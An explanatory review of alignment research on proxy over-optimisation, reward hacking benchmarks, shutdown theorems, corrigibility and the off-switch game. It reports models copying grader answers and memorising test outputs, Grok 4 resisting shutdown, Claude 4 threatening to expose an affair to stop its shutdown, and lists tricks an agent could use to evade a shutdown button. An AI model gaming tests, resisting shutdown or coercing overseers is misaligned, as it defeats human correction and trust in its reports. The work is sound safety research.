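The proxy rises throughout, while the true total rises at first and then falls below its starting value.

The loss is limited here because diversity and well-being stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved conditions under which it can grow without limit. Suppose the first extra point of revenue is worth 2 and each later point is worth half the one before, so any amount of extra revenue is worth less than 4. If each point also uses up a point of well-being worth 1, ten points leave people about 6 worse off and a thousand leave them about 996 worse off. The loss can grow this way if pushing any attribute far enough leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable,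 and if some attribute omitted from the proxy can fall far enough. This result holds whatever route the optimiser takes, as long as it pursues a fixed proxy to the end, whereas the regret bound for an assistant that doesn't know what a person wants describes the worst case.

They also studied ways out:

- The system could leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but the designer has to stop the system from affecting things that nobody has listed.
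- People could update the proxy at regular intervals to reward whatever currently matters most per unit of resources. At the start, that would be revenue and engagement. At the midway point all four attributes matter equally, so people should stop the system or change its reward.

Updating the proxy works only if the system doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, and lets them make the update. If it might waste resources without limit, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing. Combining the two methods leads to the best possible outcome in the model but requires the assumptions of both.

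A small error in the proxy can also make an agent fail at the true goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example in which an agent earns a large reward for reaching its final goal, then spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the reward is 100 and each attempt takes 1,000 steps, for an average of 0.1 per step. If the proxy mistakenly gives 5 points per step for staying at a useful halfway point, the best policy under the proxy is to stay there forever and never reach the goal.

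### Rare but enormous errors

One way RLHF limits optimisation is by penalising the model for drifting from its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether this penalty protects against errors in the reward model. They treat an answer's score as its true value plus an error, and find that the protection depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as people's heights, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one, such as financial returns.

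Suppose a new policy copies the starting model except that it gives answers scoring above some threshold *t* more often, a fraction 1/*t* of the time. This adds about a point or more to the average score, whatever *t* is. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the chance of such an answer rises from *q* to α and everything else stays in proportion, the divergence is

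α ln(α/*q*) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − *q*)).

| Threshold *t* | New chance (α) | Drift if *q* was 1/*t*³ (heavy tail) | Drift if *q* was e^−*t* (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

If the reward model's scores have a heavy tail, the same gain in average score requires less and less drift from the starting model as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues proved that there are then policies with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily little drift. If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, those policies are no more useful than the starting model. They give ordinary answers nearly all the time and occasionally give one that the reward model vastly overrates. Other policies also score well under the penalty, so training won't necessarily find these.

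If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no ceiling, relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit. This can fail without independence. Suppose a judge marks exceptional answers exactly but middling ones erratically, with errors that average zero. The very highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers, so demanding still higher scores doesn't find exceptional ones.

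*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general setting. Too much optimisation of a proxy may be useless or harmful, depending on the tail of the error distribution. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. For example, one model's scores for 16,000 chatbot answers roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for text that the reward model overrated. The best example they found was so unlikely that using it 1% of the time would add more than 13 units of drift for a gain of less than 0.03 points. Yet earlier work found that optimising against small reward models eventually reduces true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the errors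 depend on the true value, though they say a better search might find heavy tails.

A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed failure by capping the reward, but the cap may create a new error. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards, for example, would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### How often current models exploit their tests

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models took shortcuts on data-processing and programming tasks that they could also solve honestly. In one task, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to search a large log file but instead found a file meant for the grader and copied the answers. The rate of such shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining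 but then learned mainly from example answers, had a rate of 0.6%. The difference suggests that reinforcement learning is a cause, though the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

All 13 models cheated more often on harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts available. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Thaman then made cheating harder by checking each step, tightening the scoring and hiding files the models did not need. The average rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). These rates are based on small samples and a rule-based detector that could miss new ways of cheating.

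Newer models also look for shortcuts. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every coding model tested tried to obtain the answer instead of deriving it, mostly on the hardest problems. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, which made it hard to measure the model's abilities. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model could complete 11.3-hour tasks half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

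*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied optimisation pressure more directly by having coding agents build 30 programs, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination. Agents nearly always did very well on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. The gap was generally larger for larger programs, and giving agents more attempts did not reliably shrink it. In one run, an agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure, which selected by visible score, later replaced it with a 2,900-line table of memorised outputs that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

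Zhao and colleagues count any such gap as reward hacking, but deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the features worked separately but failed together, which could just be poor programming. That may be why stronger models had smaller gaps in this study, while in Thaman's study the models trained most heavily with reinforcement learning cheated more. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap for a database program from 35 points to 9 but widened it by 25 points for the compiler.

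### A fixed curve and a choice of where to stop

For a given proxy, environment, starting model and training method, it is a fixed fact how much of the true objective developers get at each level of optimisation. The relation differs between proxies, and more optimisation doesn't always end up reducing the true objective. When errors are independent and light-tailed, it keeps helping. Developers can't make a non-trivial proxy unhackable over all stochastic policies without making it equivalent to the true reward, but they can produce a better proxy. Thaman's precautions, for example, removed almost nine tenths of the exploits with few drawbacks. The theorems therefore determine how error responds to optimisation pressure, but they don't by themselves determine how difficult alignment is.

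More of the difficulty would be fixed if very capable systems could be built only by optimising a poor proxy very strongly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a principled limit on optimising general-purpose AI, because further optimisation can become harmful when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Stopping early may reduce performance (a "safety tax"). The size of that loss depends on when further optimisation starts to do harm, and nobody has measured that point for the most capable models.

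It can be hard to predict when optimising a proxy will start to lower the true reward. Skalse and colleagues describe cases in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. Hidden tests can reveal a collapse, but only if they cover the behaviour that went wrong. Sampling can also miss rare errors. If a reward model gave an absurdly high score to one answer in a million, a sample of 16,000 answers would contain no such answer about 98% of the time, while an optimiser searching for high scores might still find one.

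## Theorems about agents that accept shutdown

Developers who cannot predict when a system will start to do harm could still watch it and switch it off at the first sign of trouble. This is easy with MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, because it doesn't know that people can turn it off and can't stop them. A more capable agent might know this and be able to disable the switch, copy itself to another server, or talk its operators out of shutting it down. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) proves three theorems about when an agent would interfere with its shutdown. The paper uses "beliefs" and "preferences" as shorthand for how the agent behaves. MuZero, for example, acts as if it wants to checkmate its opponent, whatever goes on inside it.

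### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

The shutdown problem comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which defines an agent as corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its makers' attempts to correct it, including by turning it off. A corrigible agent also doesn't deceive or manipulate its makers, repairs broken safety devices or at least reports the fault, and stays correctable as it rewrites itself or builds other systems. Soares and colleagues studied shutdown because it is the crudest form of correction, and so a small model of the whole problem. They didn't expect anyone to attach a literal button to a real agent.

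In Thornley's version, the shutdown problem is to design a powerful agent that does three things:

1. It shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. It otherwise pursues its goals competently.

A program that does nothing would meet the first two requirements. The third is included because some developers will build agents that aren't shutdownable if the shutdownable ones are all useless. Soares and colleagues, unlike Thornley, also require that any agents the agent builds obey shutdown commands.

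### Paying an agent to shut down

Soares and colleagues studied agents that maximise expected utility. Suppose such an agent expects a utility of 10 if it keeps running and 0 if someone presses its shutdown button. If it leaves the button alone, the chance of a press is 0.5 and its expected utility is 5. If it interferes, the chance falls to 0.1 and its expected utility rises to 9. The agent would therefore give up any amount of utility below 4 to interfere.

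Giving the agent some utility for shutting down can make it cause a press instead of preventing one. If shutdown is worth *c*, leaving the button alone is worth 5 + 0.5*c* and interfering is worth 9 + 0.1*c*, so the agent gains 0.4 × (10 − *c*) by interfering. Setting *c* at 8 cuts the gain to 0.8. At 15 the agent would lose by interfering, but it would gain 2 by raising the chance of a press to 0.9, if it could. Soares and colleagues proved that however much utility the agent loses by manipulating the button, a low enough utility for shutdown makes it prevent the press, and a high enough one makes it cause the press. Causing a press can also be dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do something harmful so that its programmers press it.

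Goldstein and Robinson (2024) argue in *Shutdown seeking AI* that this danger is less serious than it sounds. An agent that wants to shut down and can reach its button will press it. If such an agent escaped human control, it would turn itself off instead of harming people, so its wish to shut down would work as a tripwire. Their argument is weaker when the agent cannot reach the button, which is the case where the worry of Soares and colleagues is strongest.

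In the example, only a payoff of exactly 10 removes both incentives, although a payoff close to 10 is enough if manipulation itself lowers the agent's utility. But the value of continuing changes as the agent works. An agent that wins a lottery expects more from continuing than its designers assumed, and one that suffers a setback expects less. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that these results follow directly from maximising expected utility, not from anything special about shutdown. The same agent would try to cause or prevent any event that changed its expected utility.

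Soares and colleagues also tried a variation on Stuart Armstrong's idea, continually adjusting the payoff so that the agent expects the same amount whether or not the shutdown button is pressed. They proved that, before anyone presses the button, the agent acts exactly as if it believed nobody would press it. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines respond to the shutdown signal takes one extra minute, the agent won't do it, however dangerous the machines would be after a shutdown. Armstrong's own version avoids this fault, but its agent acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

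### Three actions and two kinds of "no preference"

Thornley's theorems cover more agents than these, since his First and Second Theorems don't require an agent to have utilities at all. He imagines a "shutdown-influencing state", in which the agent can do one of three things:

- **Leave** the button alone, in which case it expects a press with probability *g*.
- Try to **Prevent** a press, which lowers the probability to *f*.
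- Try to **Cause** a press, which raises it to *h*.

These probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. At the next step, either someone has pressed the button and the agent shuts down at once, or nobody has and it carries on. In this setting, the agent's action uses no resources and affects what comes after only by changing the chances of these two outcomes.

The agent has preferences over trajectories, meaning whole histories of situations and actions, and over lotteries between them. If it does not prefer either of two options, it may be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap. Any improvement to one option, however small, turns indifference into a preference, while a preferential gap can persist after a small improvement. Someone offered two identical £20 notes is indifferent, because she would take either one if it came with an extra penny. Someone choosing between careers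 in nursing and teaching has a preferential gap if she has no preference and still would have none if nursing paid £100 a year more.

### The First Theorem: preferences lead to interference

The First Theorem applies to agents that meet six conditions:

- *Option Set Independence*. The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- *Backward Induction*. The agent predicts what it would get or choose at the next step after each action, and judges its actions by those predictions.
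- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*. If two trajectories differ only in whether the agent chose Leave, Prevent or Cause, it is indifferent between them. It may still care whether anyone pressed the button.
- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries*. Moving probability from one thing to another makes no difference to the agent if it is indifferent between the two. For example, if it is indifferent between apples and pears, it is indifferent between a 30% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of a pear, other things equal.
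- *Transitivity*. If the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
- *Better Chances*. The agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A, with B otherwise, to a lower chance of A, with B otherwise.

By the theorem, such an agent will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers the outcome in which nobody presses the button, and Cause if it prefers the outcome in which someone does.

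To see why, suppose the agent prefers to keep running, and let *f*, *g* and *h* be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The proof goes as follows:

1. By Backward Induction, the agent treats Prevent as a 0.9 chance of running and a 0.1 chance of shutdown. Leave gives it a 0.5 chance of running, and Cause a 0.1 chance.
2. Running after Prevent differs from running after Leave or Cause only in what the agent did to the button. The two indifference conditions therefore make it indifferent between all three ways of running, and between all three ways of shutting down.
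3. By Transitivity, if it prefers running to shutdown after one of the actions, it has the same preference after the others.
4. By Better Chances, it prefers a 0.9 chance of running to a 0.5 or a 0.1 chance.
5. Because it doesn't mind which action led there, it prefers Prevent to both Leave and Cause. Thornley assumes that an agent never takes an action when it prefers another that is available, so it chooses Prevent.

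If the agent prefers shutdown, the same steps lead to Cause.

The proof doesn't depend on how strong the preference is. An agent that barely prefers to keep running will still choose Prevent, even if that lowers the chance of a press only from 50% to 49.9%, because in this setting the agent loses nothing by interfering. If the agent has no preference between running and shutting down, the theorem doesn't apply. Better Chances then implies that it also has no preference between higher and lower chances of a press, so it has no reason to interfere, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will choose Leave.

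### The Second Theorem: useful agents usually have a preference

The Second Theorem makes it difficult to keep an agent safe by making it not care about being switched off. Besides Option Set Independence and Transitivity, the theorem assumes *Completeness*, which rules out preferential gaps by requiring that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If such an agent has no preference between A and B, then anything it prefers to A it also prefers to B, and anything it considers worse than A it also considers worse than B. The same holds with A and B swapped.

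In the proof, ruling out gaps means that an agent with no preference between A and B is indifferent between them. By transitivity, A and B then have the same place in the agent's ranking, so anything above one is also above the other.

Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. It can shut down early, after a short trajectory, or late, after a long one, and can find between 0 and 5 facts on either. A competent agent prefers more facts to fewer, at least when the trajectories are equally long. Suppose it is indifferent between finding three facts on a short trajectory and three on a long one. It must then prefer four on a long trajectory to three on a short one, and four on a short trajectory to three on a long one. It can therefore be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long trajectory. Of the 36 pairs of a short and a long trajectory, it can be indifferent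 about at most six, so it has a preference in at least 30. If it could find up to 100 facts, it could be indifferent about fewer than 1% of the pairs.

These fractions count possible pairs and don't measure how often an agent would face each one. The theorem also doesn't determine whether the agent would prefer the short trajectory or the long one. But an agent that cared only about the number of facts would want to keep running whenever it expected to find another.

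An agent could instead prefer more facts to fewer on equally long trajectories and have a preferential gap between every short trajectory and every long one. It would then have no preference in any of the 36 pairs. The proof doesn't apply to this agent because its preferences violate Completeness.

### The Third Theorem: patient agents will pay

Interfering with shutdown usually sets an agent back, because disabling a switch takes time it could spend on its task. Thornley asks whether this loss would be enough to deter the agent. For the Third Theorem, he uses a number to represent how well the agent does at each step. He again assumes Option Set Independence, Completeness and Transitivity, and adds *Pareto Indifference*, which means that the agent cares only about those numbers and about when shutdown comes. The theorem is about patience, the willingness to accept less now for more later.

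Return to the agent that discovers facts. A useful one should prefer finding no facts at the first step and 101 at the second to finding 50 at the first and none at the second. Suppose also that it doesn't care whether it shuts down immediately or stays idle for one step first. Now compare three trajectories:

| Trajectory | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 facts | 101 facts | shutdown |
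| B | 50 facts | 0 facts | shutdown |
| C | 50 facts | shutdown | |

The agent prefers A to B because it is patient, and it is indifferent between B and C, so it prefers A to C. It would give up 50 facts at the first step to avoid shutdown at the second.

The general proof starts from any trajectory that someone could cut short by pressing the button. By Completeness, the agent prefers the long trajectory, prefers the shorter one, or is indifferent. If it prefers the long trajectory, then because it is patient, it likes even more a version in which it gives something up early and gains more later. By Transitivity it prefers that version to shutdown, so it would accept an early loss to keep the button unpressed. If it prefers the shorter trajectory, then because it is patient, it likes the original long trajectory better than a version with a little more early and much less later. It therefore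 prefers shutdown to that version, and would give up the early gain to have someone press the button. An indifferent agent would accept either kind of loss.

The more patient an agent is, the larger the early loss it will accept to interfere with its shutdown button, so the patience that makes it useful also makes it harder to keep shutdownable. Developers could train an impatient agent by giving smaller rewards for later results, but impatience limits what it can do, and an agent with no patience would, Thornley says, seem to be flailing wildly. How much an agent's willingness to accept a loss matters depends on how large a loss interfering requires. In the earlier example, preventing the press was worth 4 to the agent, so a well-guarded button would be safe if disabling it meant losing 5. If the agent stood to gain 20 by continuing instead of 10, prevention would be worth 8 and the same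 guard would no longer deter it. Security can therefore keep a system shutdownable, but it has to improve as the agent stands to gain more from continuing.

### Which condition to break

Thornley presents the theorems as a guide for designers. Designers can be no more confident that an agent won't interfere with its shutdown button than they are that it violates at least one of the conditions. He therefore asks of each condition whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would keep the agent shutdownable. Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires the conditions, but for this purpose designers only need to know whether the agent meets them.

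| Condition | What violating it would involve | Thornley's view |
|---|---|---|
| Backward Induction | Not thinking even one step ahead | Hard to see how the agent could be useful |
| Better Chances | Not preferring better odds of a better outcome | Fails a minimum standard of sensible choice |
| Transitivity, or Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Preferences that don't chain together, or odd reactions to shifted odds | Perhaps trainable, but hard to see how it would help |
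| Option Set Independence | Preferences that change with the available options | Some promise, but the known design has the faults that Soares and colleagues found |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Disliking interference for its own sake | At most part of a solution |
| Patience | Caring little about later results | Promising, but reduces usefulness |
| Completeness | Preferential gaps | The route he is exploring |

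He found no condition for which the answer to both questions was a clear yes. His own work concerns agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, such as the fact-finder with preference gaps described above.

Thornley doesn't trust training an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button, though this seems the most natural choice. Suppose developers put an agent in a room where it can block a person's way to the button, and lower its reward whenever it does. Once it stops blocking, it may have acquired a general aversion to interference, or only an aversion to blocking people's way. If it has only the narrower aversion, it could still mislead the person with bad arguments, set up a decoy button, get another agent to do the blocking, or make a copy of itself that ignores the button. Developers can train against each trick they think of, but an agent that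 had learned only a list of forbidden tricks would fit that training equally well. The Third Theorem adds to the worry, because a patient agent may accept losses to find a trick that isn't on the list.

The aversion might also be too weak. In training, it may outweigh everything the agent could gain by interfering, but after release the agent may find a far larger opportunity. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving shutdown commands strict priority over every other task, so that no gain elsewhere could outweigh them. This would fix an aversion that is too weak, but not one that is too narrow. Strict priority can also waste valuable resources. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent told to preserve its ability to shut down "at all costs" might check that ability again and again.

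Soares and colleagues object to penalties more generally. If an agent would gain by deceiving its programmers, and its reward function penalizes whatever it classes as deception, the agent has a reason to look for methods that the function doesn't penalize. They compare the penalty to fitting a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread, and would rather build an agent that has no reason to look for such methods.

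### Does a request change the agent's mind?

Thorstad does not dispute the proofs, but he argues that the First Theorem only weakly supports the claim that capable AI agents would resist shutdown in a disaster, because it leaves out the moment when a person asks the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something revolting it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. The dog's preference when given a command differs from its preference without one, and in the shutdown-influencing state nobody has given the agent a command.

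He also changes the problem by replacing the button with a shutdown request and considering only situations in which the agent's actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He drops the rule against causing shutdown, since an agent about to cause a disaster might do well to encourage people to stop it.

One of his two objections is that a shutdown request gives the agent new information. Suppose continuing is worth 10 if all goes well and −1,000 if it leads to catastrophe, while shutdown is worth 0. If the agent thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, continuing is worth about 9, so it prefers to continue. If an urgent request raises its estimate to 5%, continuing is worth about −40, so it prefers to shut down. With these values, it prefers shutdown whenever its estimate is above about 1%. The theorem still holds, but its second half now applies,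 and the agent tries to bring about shutdown. The off-switch game, a model Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, rests on similar reasoning.

A defender of the theorems can answer that the agent has to care about the catastrophe. If it wants only paperclips, a human's alarm about human extinction is no evidence that there will be fewer paperclips. Thorstad replies that the pessimist must then argue that agents will be that unconcerned, and adds that a catastrophe would badly set back many goals. An agent that does care may still misread the request. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is uncertain about its goal and tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction. Its programmers assume that they can correct it by showing that they are unhappy. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would resist being switched off before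 it could drug them. It learns from people's reactions only in the ways its designers specified, and they specified those ways wrongly.

Thorstad's other objection concerns Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Once a request is part of the trajectory, choosing Prevent means disobeying someone. An agent that respects people's wishes would be averse to that, so it would violate the condition without any special training about buttons. He thinks the difficulty of training this aversion matters only if one already assumes that the agent would otherwise cause catastrophes and ignore pleas to stop. He grants Thornley that agents won't always do what people want, but argues that this need not make them dangerous, giving his dog as an example.

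The defender's best answer is that Thornley asks how developers could be sure. A general respect for requests may well violate the condition, but developers have to know that the agent has it, that it extends to tricks nobody has thought of, and that it survives a large temptation. The same doubts about generality and strength apply to a trained aversion. Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't show such respect to be unlikely, so anyone who uses the theorem to argue that catastrophe is probable needs further evidence about what training produces.

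The evidence so far is thin. In Schlatter and colleagues' experiment with math problems, Grok 4 still resisted shutdown 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over everything else. Thorstad recounts a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. No one had asked Claude to stop, so the experiment was closer to Thornley's setting than to Thorstad's. An agent that finds out about a shutdown in advance can act before any request changes its beliefs. This matters for Thorstad's version of the problem too, because he requires the agent not to prevent requests. But his argument is about cases where continuing would cause a catastrophe, and neither experiment tested such a case.

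### What is fixed

No agent can meet the six conditions of the First Theorem, prefer to keep running, and leave the button alone when it could prevent a press at no cost. Nor can a fact-finder have complete, transitive preferences that don't vary with the options, always want more facts, and have no preference in seven of the 36 pairs.

Which of the theorems' conditions a real agent meets depends on its training method and data, and researchers know little about it. Current language models may not meet the conditions consistently. Li and colleagues' experiment with random tokens suggests that a model's preferences may shift with the wording of a question. Such inconsistency doesn't make a model safe. An agent must violate a condition to be reliably shutdownable, but violating one isn't enough, and an agent with erratic preferences might prevent shutdown on one occasion and accept it on the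 next. The violation has to remove the incentive to interfere with shutdown in every situation where interference is possible.

How the theorems apply to useful agents is less certain than the proofs. Thornley argues that an agent has to be, "by and large", discriminating and patient to be useful. An agent that answers one question at a time may need very little patience, while one that runs a year-long research project needs a lot. The trade-off is therefore worse for the tasks that developers most want to hand over, but nobody has measured how much patience any particular job requires. Preferential gaps would remove much of the trade-off, because an agent could be patient and discriminating when comparing trajectories of the same length and still have no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

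## Designs that avoid the shutdown theorems and what they cost

Two designs for shutdownable agents have the most developed theory. One makes an agent uncertain about what people want, so that a person's wish to stop it counts as evidence that it should stop. The other gives an agent incomplete preferences, which violate the Completeness condition in Thornley's theorems. Both designs have drawbacks, some of which developers can reduce with more work.

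### An agent that is unsure what people want

The off-switch game, a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, has two players, a person and an AI assistant. The assistant wants whatever the person wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering a single action, and it can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person either allow the action or switch the assistant off.

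Suppose the assistant thinks the action is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −20) = 4. If the assistant waits, a person who knows what she wants will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) = 8, and the assistant leaves the switch alone. The same reasoning holds whenever it thinks the action could be good or bad for her. If it were certain that the action was good, waiting would be worth no more than acting.

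Human error weakens the result. If the person chooses wrongly one time in ten, waiting is worth 6.8, still more than the 4 from acting alone. Acting alone is better only if she errs more than a third of the time. But if the assistant learns more about her and becomes 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.7, and waiting is better only if she errs less than 2% of the time. An assistant that learns quickly may therefore stop deferring to a person even though she is no less reliable than before.

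*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that when people are not fully rational, an assistant stays under their supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what they want instead of producing a single best guess. The paper also finds that the way developers collect preferences can create apparent mistakes. A rater forced to choose between two answers she can't compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. An assistant that assumes she can rank everything will treat the reversal as an error, which gives it less reason to defer to her. The paper concludes that assistants must allow for incomplete preferences in people.

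The burden of asking also has to be small. If the person loses 5 points by being interrupted, waiting in the original example is worth 3, and the assistant does better by acting at once. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the game's main results require free feedback. Sven Neth's 2025 paper *Off-switching not guaranteed* also challenges the result.

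### When the assistant knows something the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the assistant knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and show that an assistant may then do best by avoiding shutdown, even if it shares the person's goals and the person is perfectly rational.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code that works on only one version, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

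| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for permission. The person has to decide without knowing which code the assistant has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The average result is 1.

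The pair can do better if the assistant runs the code for version 1.0 without asking, which is worth 1 on average, and asks only when it has the code for version 2.0. She then knows from the request which code it is, so she agrees only if she has version 2.0. The average result rises to (0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 5) = 1.75. No pair of strategies does better, so an assistant that maximises the person's expected benefit will sometimes act without asking her.

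If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make the right choice every time, for an average of 2, and it could always defer. Garber and colleagues proved that full disclosure has this effect in general, but they also found cases in which giving the person more information, giving the assistant less, or letting the two exchange a limited number of messages makes the best assistant defer less often. Developers can reduce the loss from deference by making an assistant's knowledge easier to share, but a small improvement in communication can make deference worse. The gap in knowledge between assistant and user is also likely to grow as assistants become more capable.

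Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. The assistant in the off-switch game already has the goal of giving people what they want, so the design seems to require solving the alignment problem before it can make an agent safe to switch off. If developers could reliably give an agent that goal, they would need an off switch much less.

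### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley's own proposal is meant to work even when developers have failed to give an agent the right goals. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, recommends training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent prefers some trajectories to others when shutdown comes at the same time in both, but has no preference between trajectories in which shutdown comes at different times. "Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and has no preference if it chooses at random.

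This seems to imply that the agent would resist shutdown at random. Thornley replies that an agent in the real world never chooses between two certain lengths of life. If it gave some length a probability of zero, no later evidence could raise that probability, so a competent agent gives every possible length at least a small probability, and resisting shutdown only changes those probabilities.

The argument next needs the agent not to give anything up to change the odds among options when it has no preference between them. For example, someone with no preference among five flavours of ice cream would not pay a dollar to bias a wheel that picks one of them. Thornley expects training to teach agents this, because an agent that paid a barista to hand it the left one of two identical cups of coffee would be wasting its user's money. Together with further conditions that he expects competent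 agents to meet, this implies what he calls Neutrality, which means that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between different times of shutdown.

He illustrates Neutrality with an agent that wants only paperclips. Resisting shutdown would take the time it needs to make one paperclip, but would probably let it run for another step:

| Choice | Total if shutdown comes early | Total if shutdown comes late | Average total |
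|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised its average total would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the two choices separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both columns, so it allows shutdown, even though its goal is badly wrong.

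The result depends on the agent losing something by resisting shutdown, and Thornley thinks it almost always does. One exception is an agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button. It would do this only by accident, and having several independent ways to shut it down would deal with the problem. Another is an agent that would take its own successful resistance as a sign that it is powerful, and so expect more paperclips if it resisted and survived. Thornley argues that such an agent would put very few resources into resisting, because surviving with little effort would be even better evidence of power. Developers can also make resisting worse for the agent, for example by giving it a mild dislike of resistance, which need not be strong or general enough to prevent resistance by itself.

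### Investing for the future

A neutral agent might seem unable to plan ahead. Suppose an agent that manages a user's money can either earn $1 now, or earn nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. Taking the $1 is better if shutdown comes early, and waiting is better if it comes late, so neutrality doesn't settle the choice.

Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, from Neutrality and some further assumptions. A neutral+ agent adds up an option's utility for each possible shutdown time, without weighting by how likely each time is under that option. Taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. Thornley compares this agent to a person who is certain that nothing could change their chance of dying at each moment. That person would still save for the future but wouldn't spend anything on avoiding death.

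Developers can choose how much weight the agent gives each possible shutdown time. If a dollar counted four times as much when shutdown came early, taking the money now would score 4 + 1 = 5, while investing would score 3. Developers would set these weights by training the agent to be indifferent between particular gambles. The agent can then behave as if early shutdown were rare or common, but not as if its own actions affected the chance of early shutdown.

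### Can someone exploit incomplete preferences?

Agents with incomplete preferences may be open to a "money pump", a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Suppose the fact-finding agent from Thornley's Second Theorem has a short trajectory with four facts. Someone offers to swap it for a long trajectory with three facts, and then to swap that for a short trajectory with three facts. The agent has no preference in either trade, so it may accept both and lose a fact for nothing. An agent that foresaw this might complete its preferences to protect itself, and would then no longer satisfy POST.

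Thornley replies that the agent can decide, before accepting the first trade, to refuse a later one that would leave it with less than it started with, and then stick to that plan. Some philosophers think it is irrational to let past options affect present choices in this way, but, as with the theorems' conditions, a designer only needs to know whether an agent can do it. Developers must also train agents to keep to their plans.

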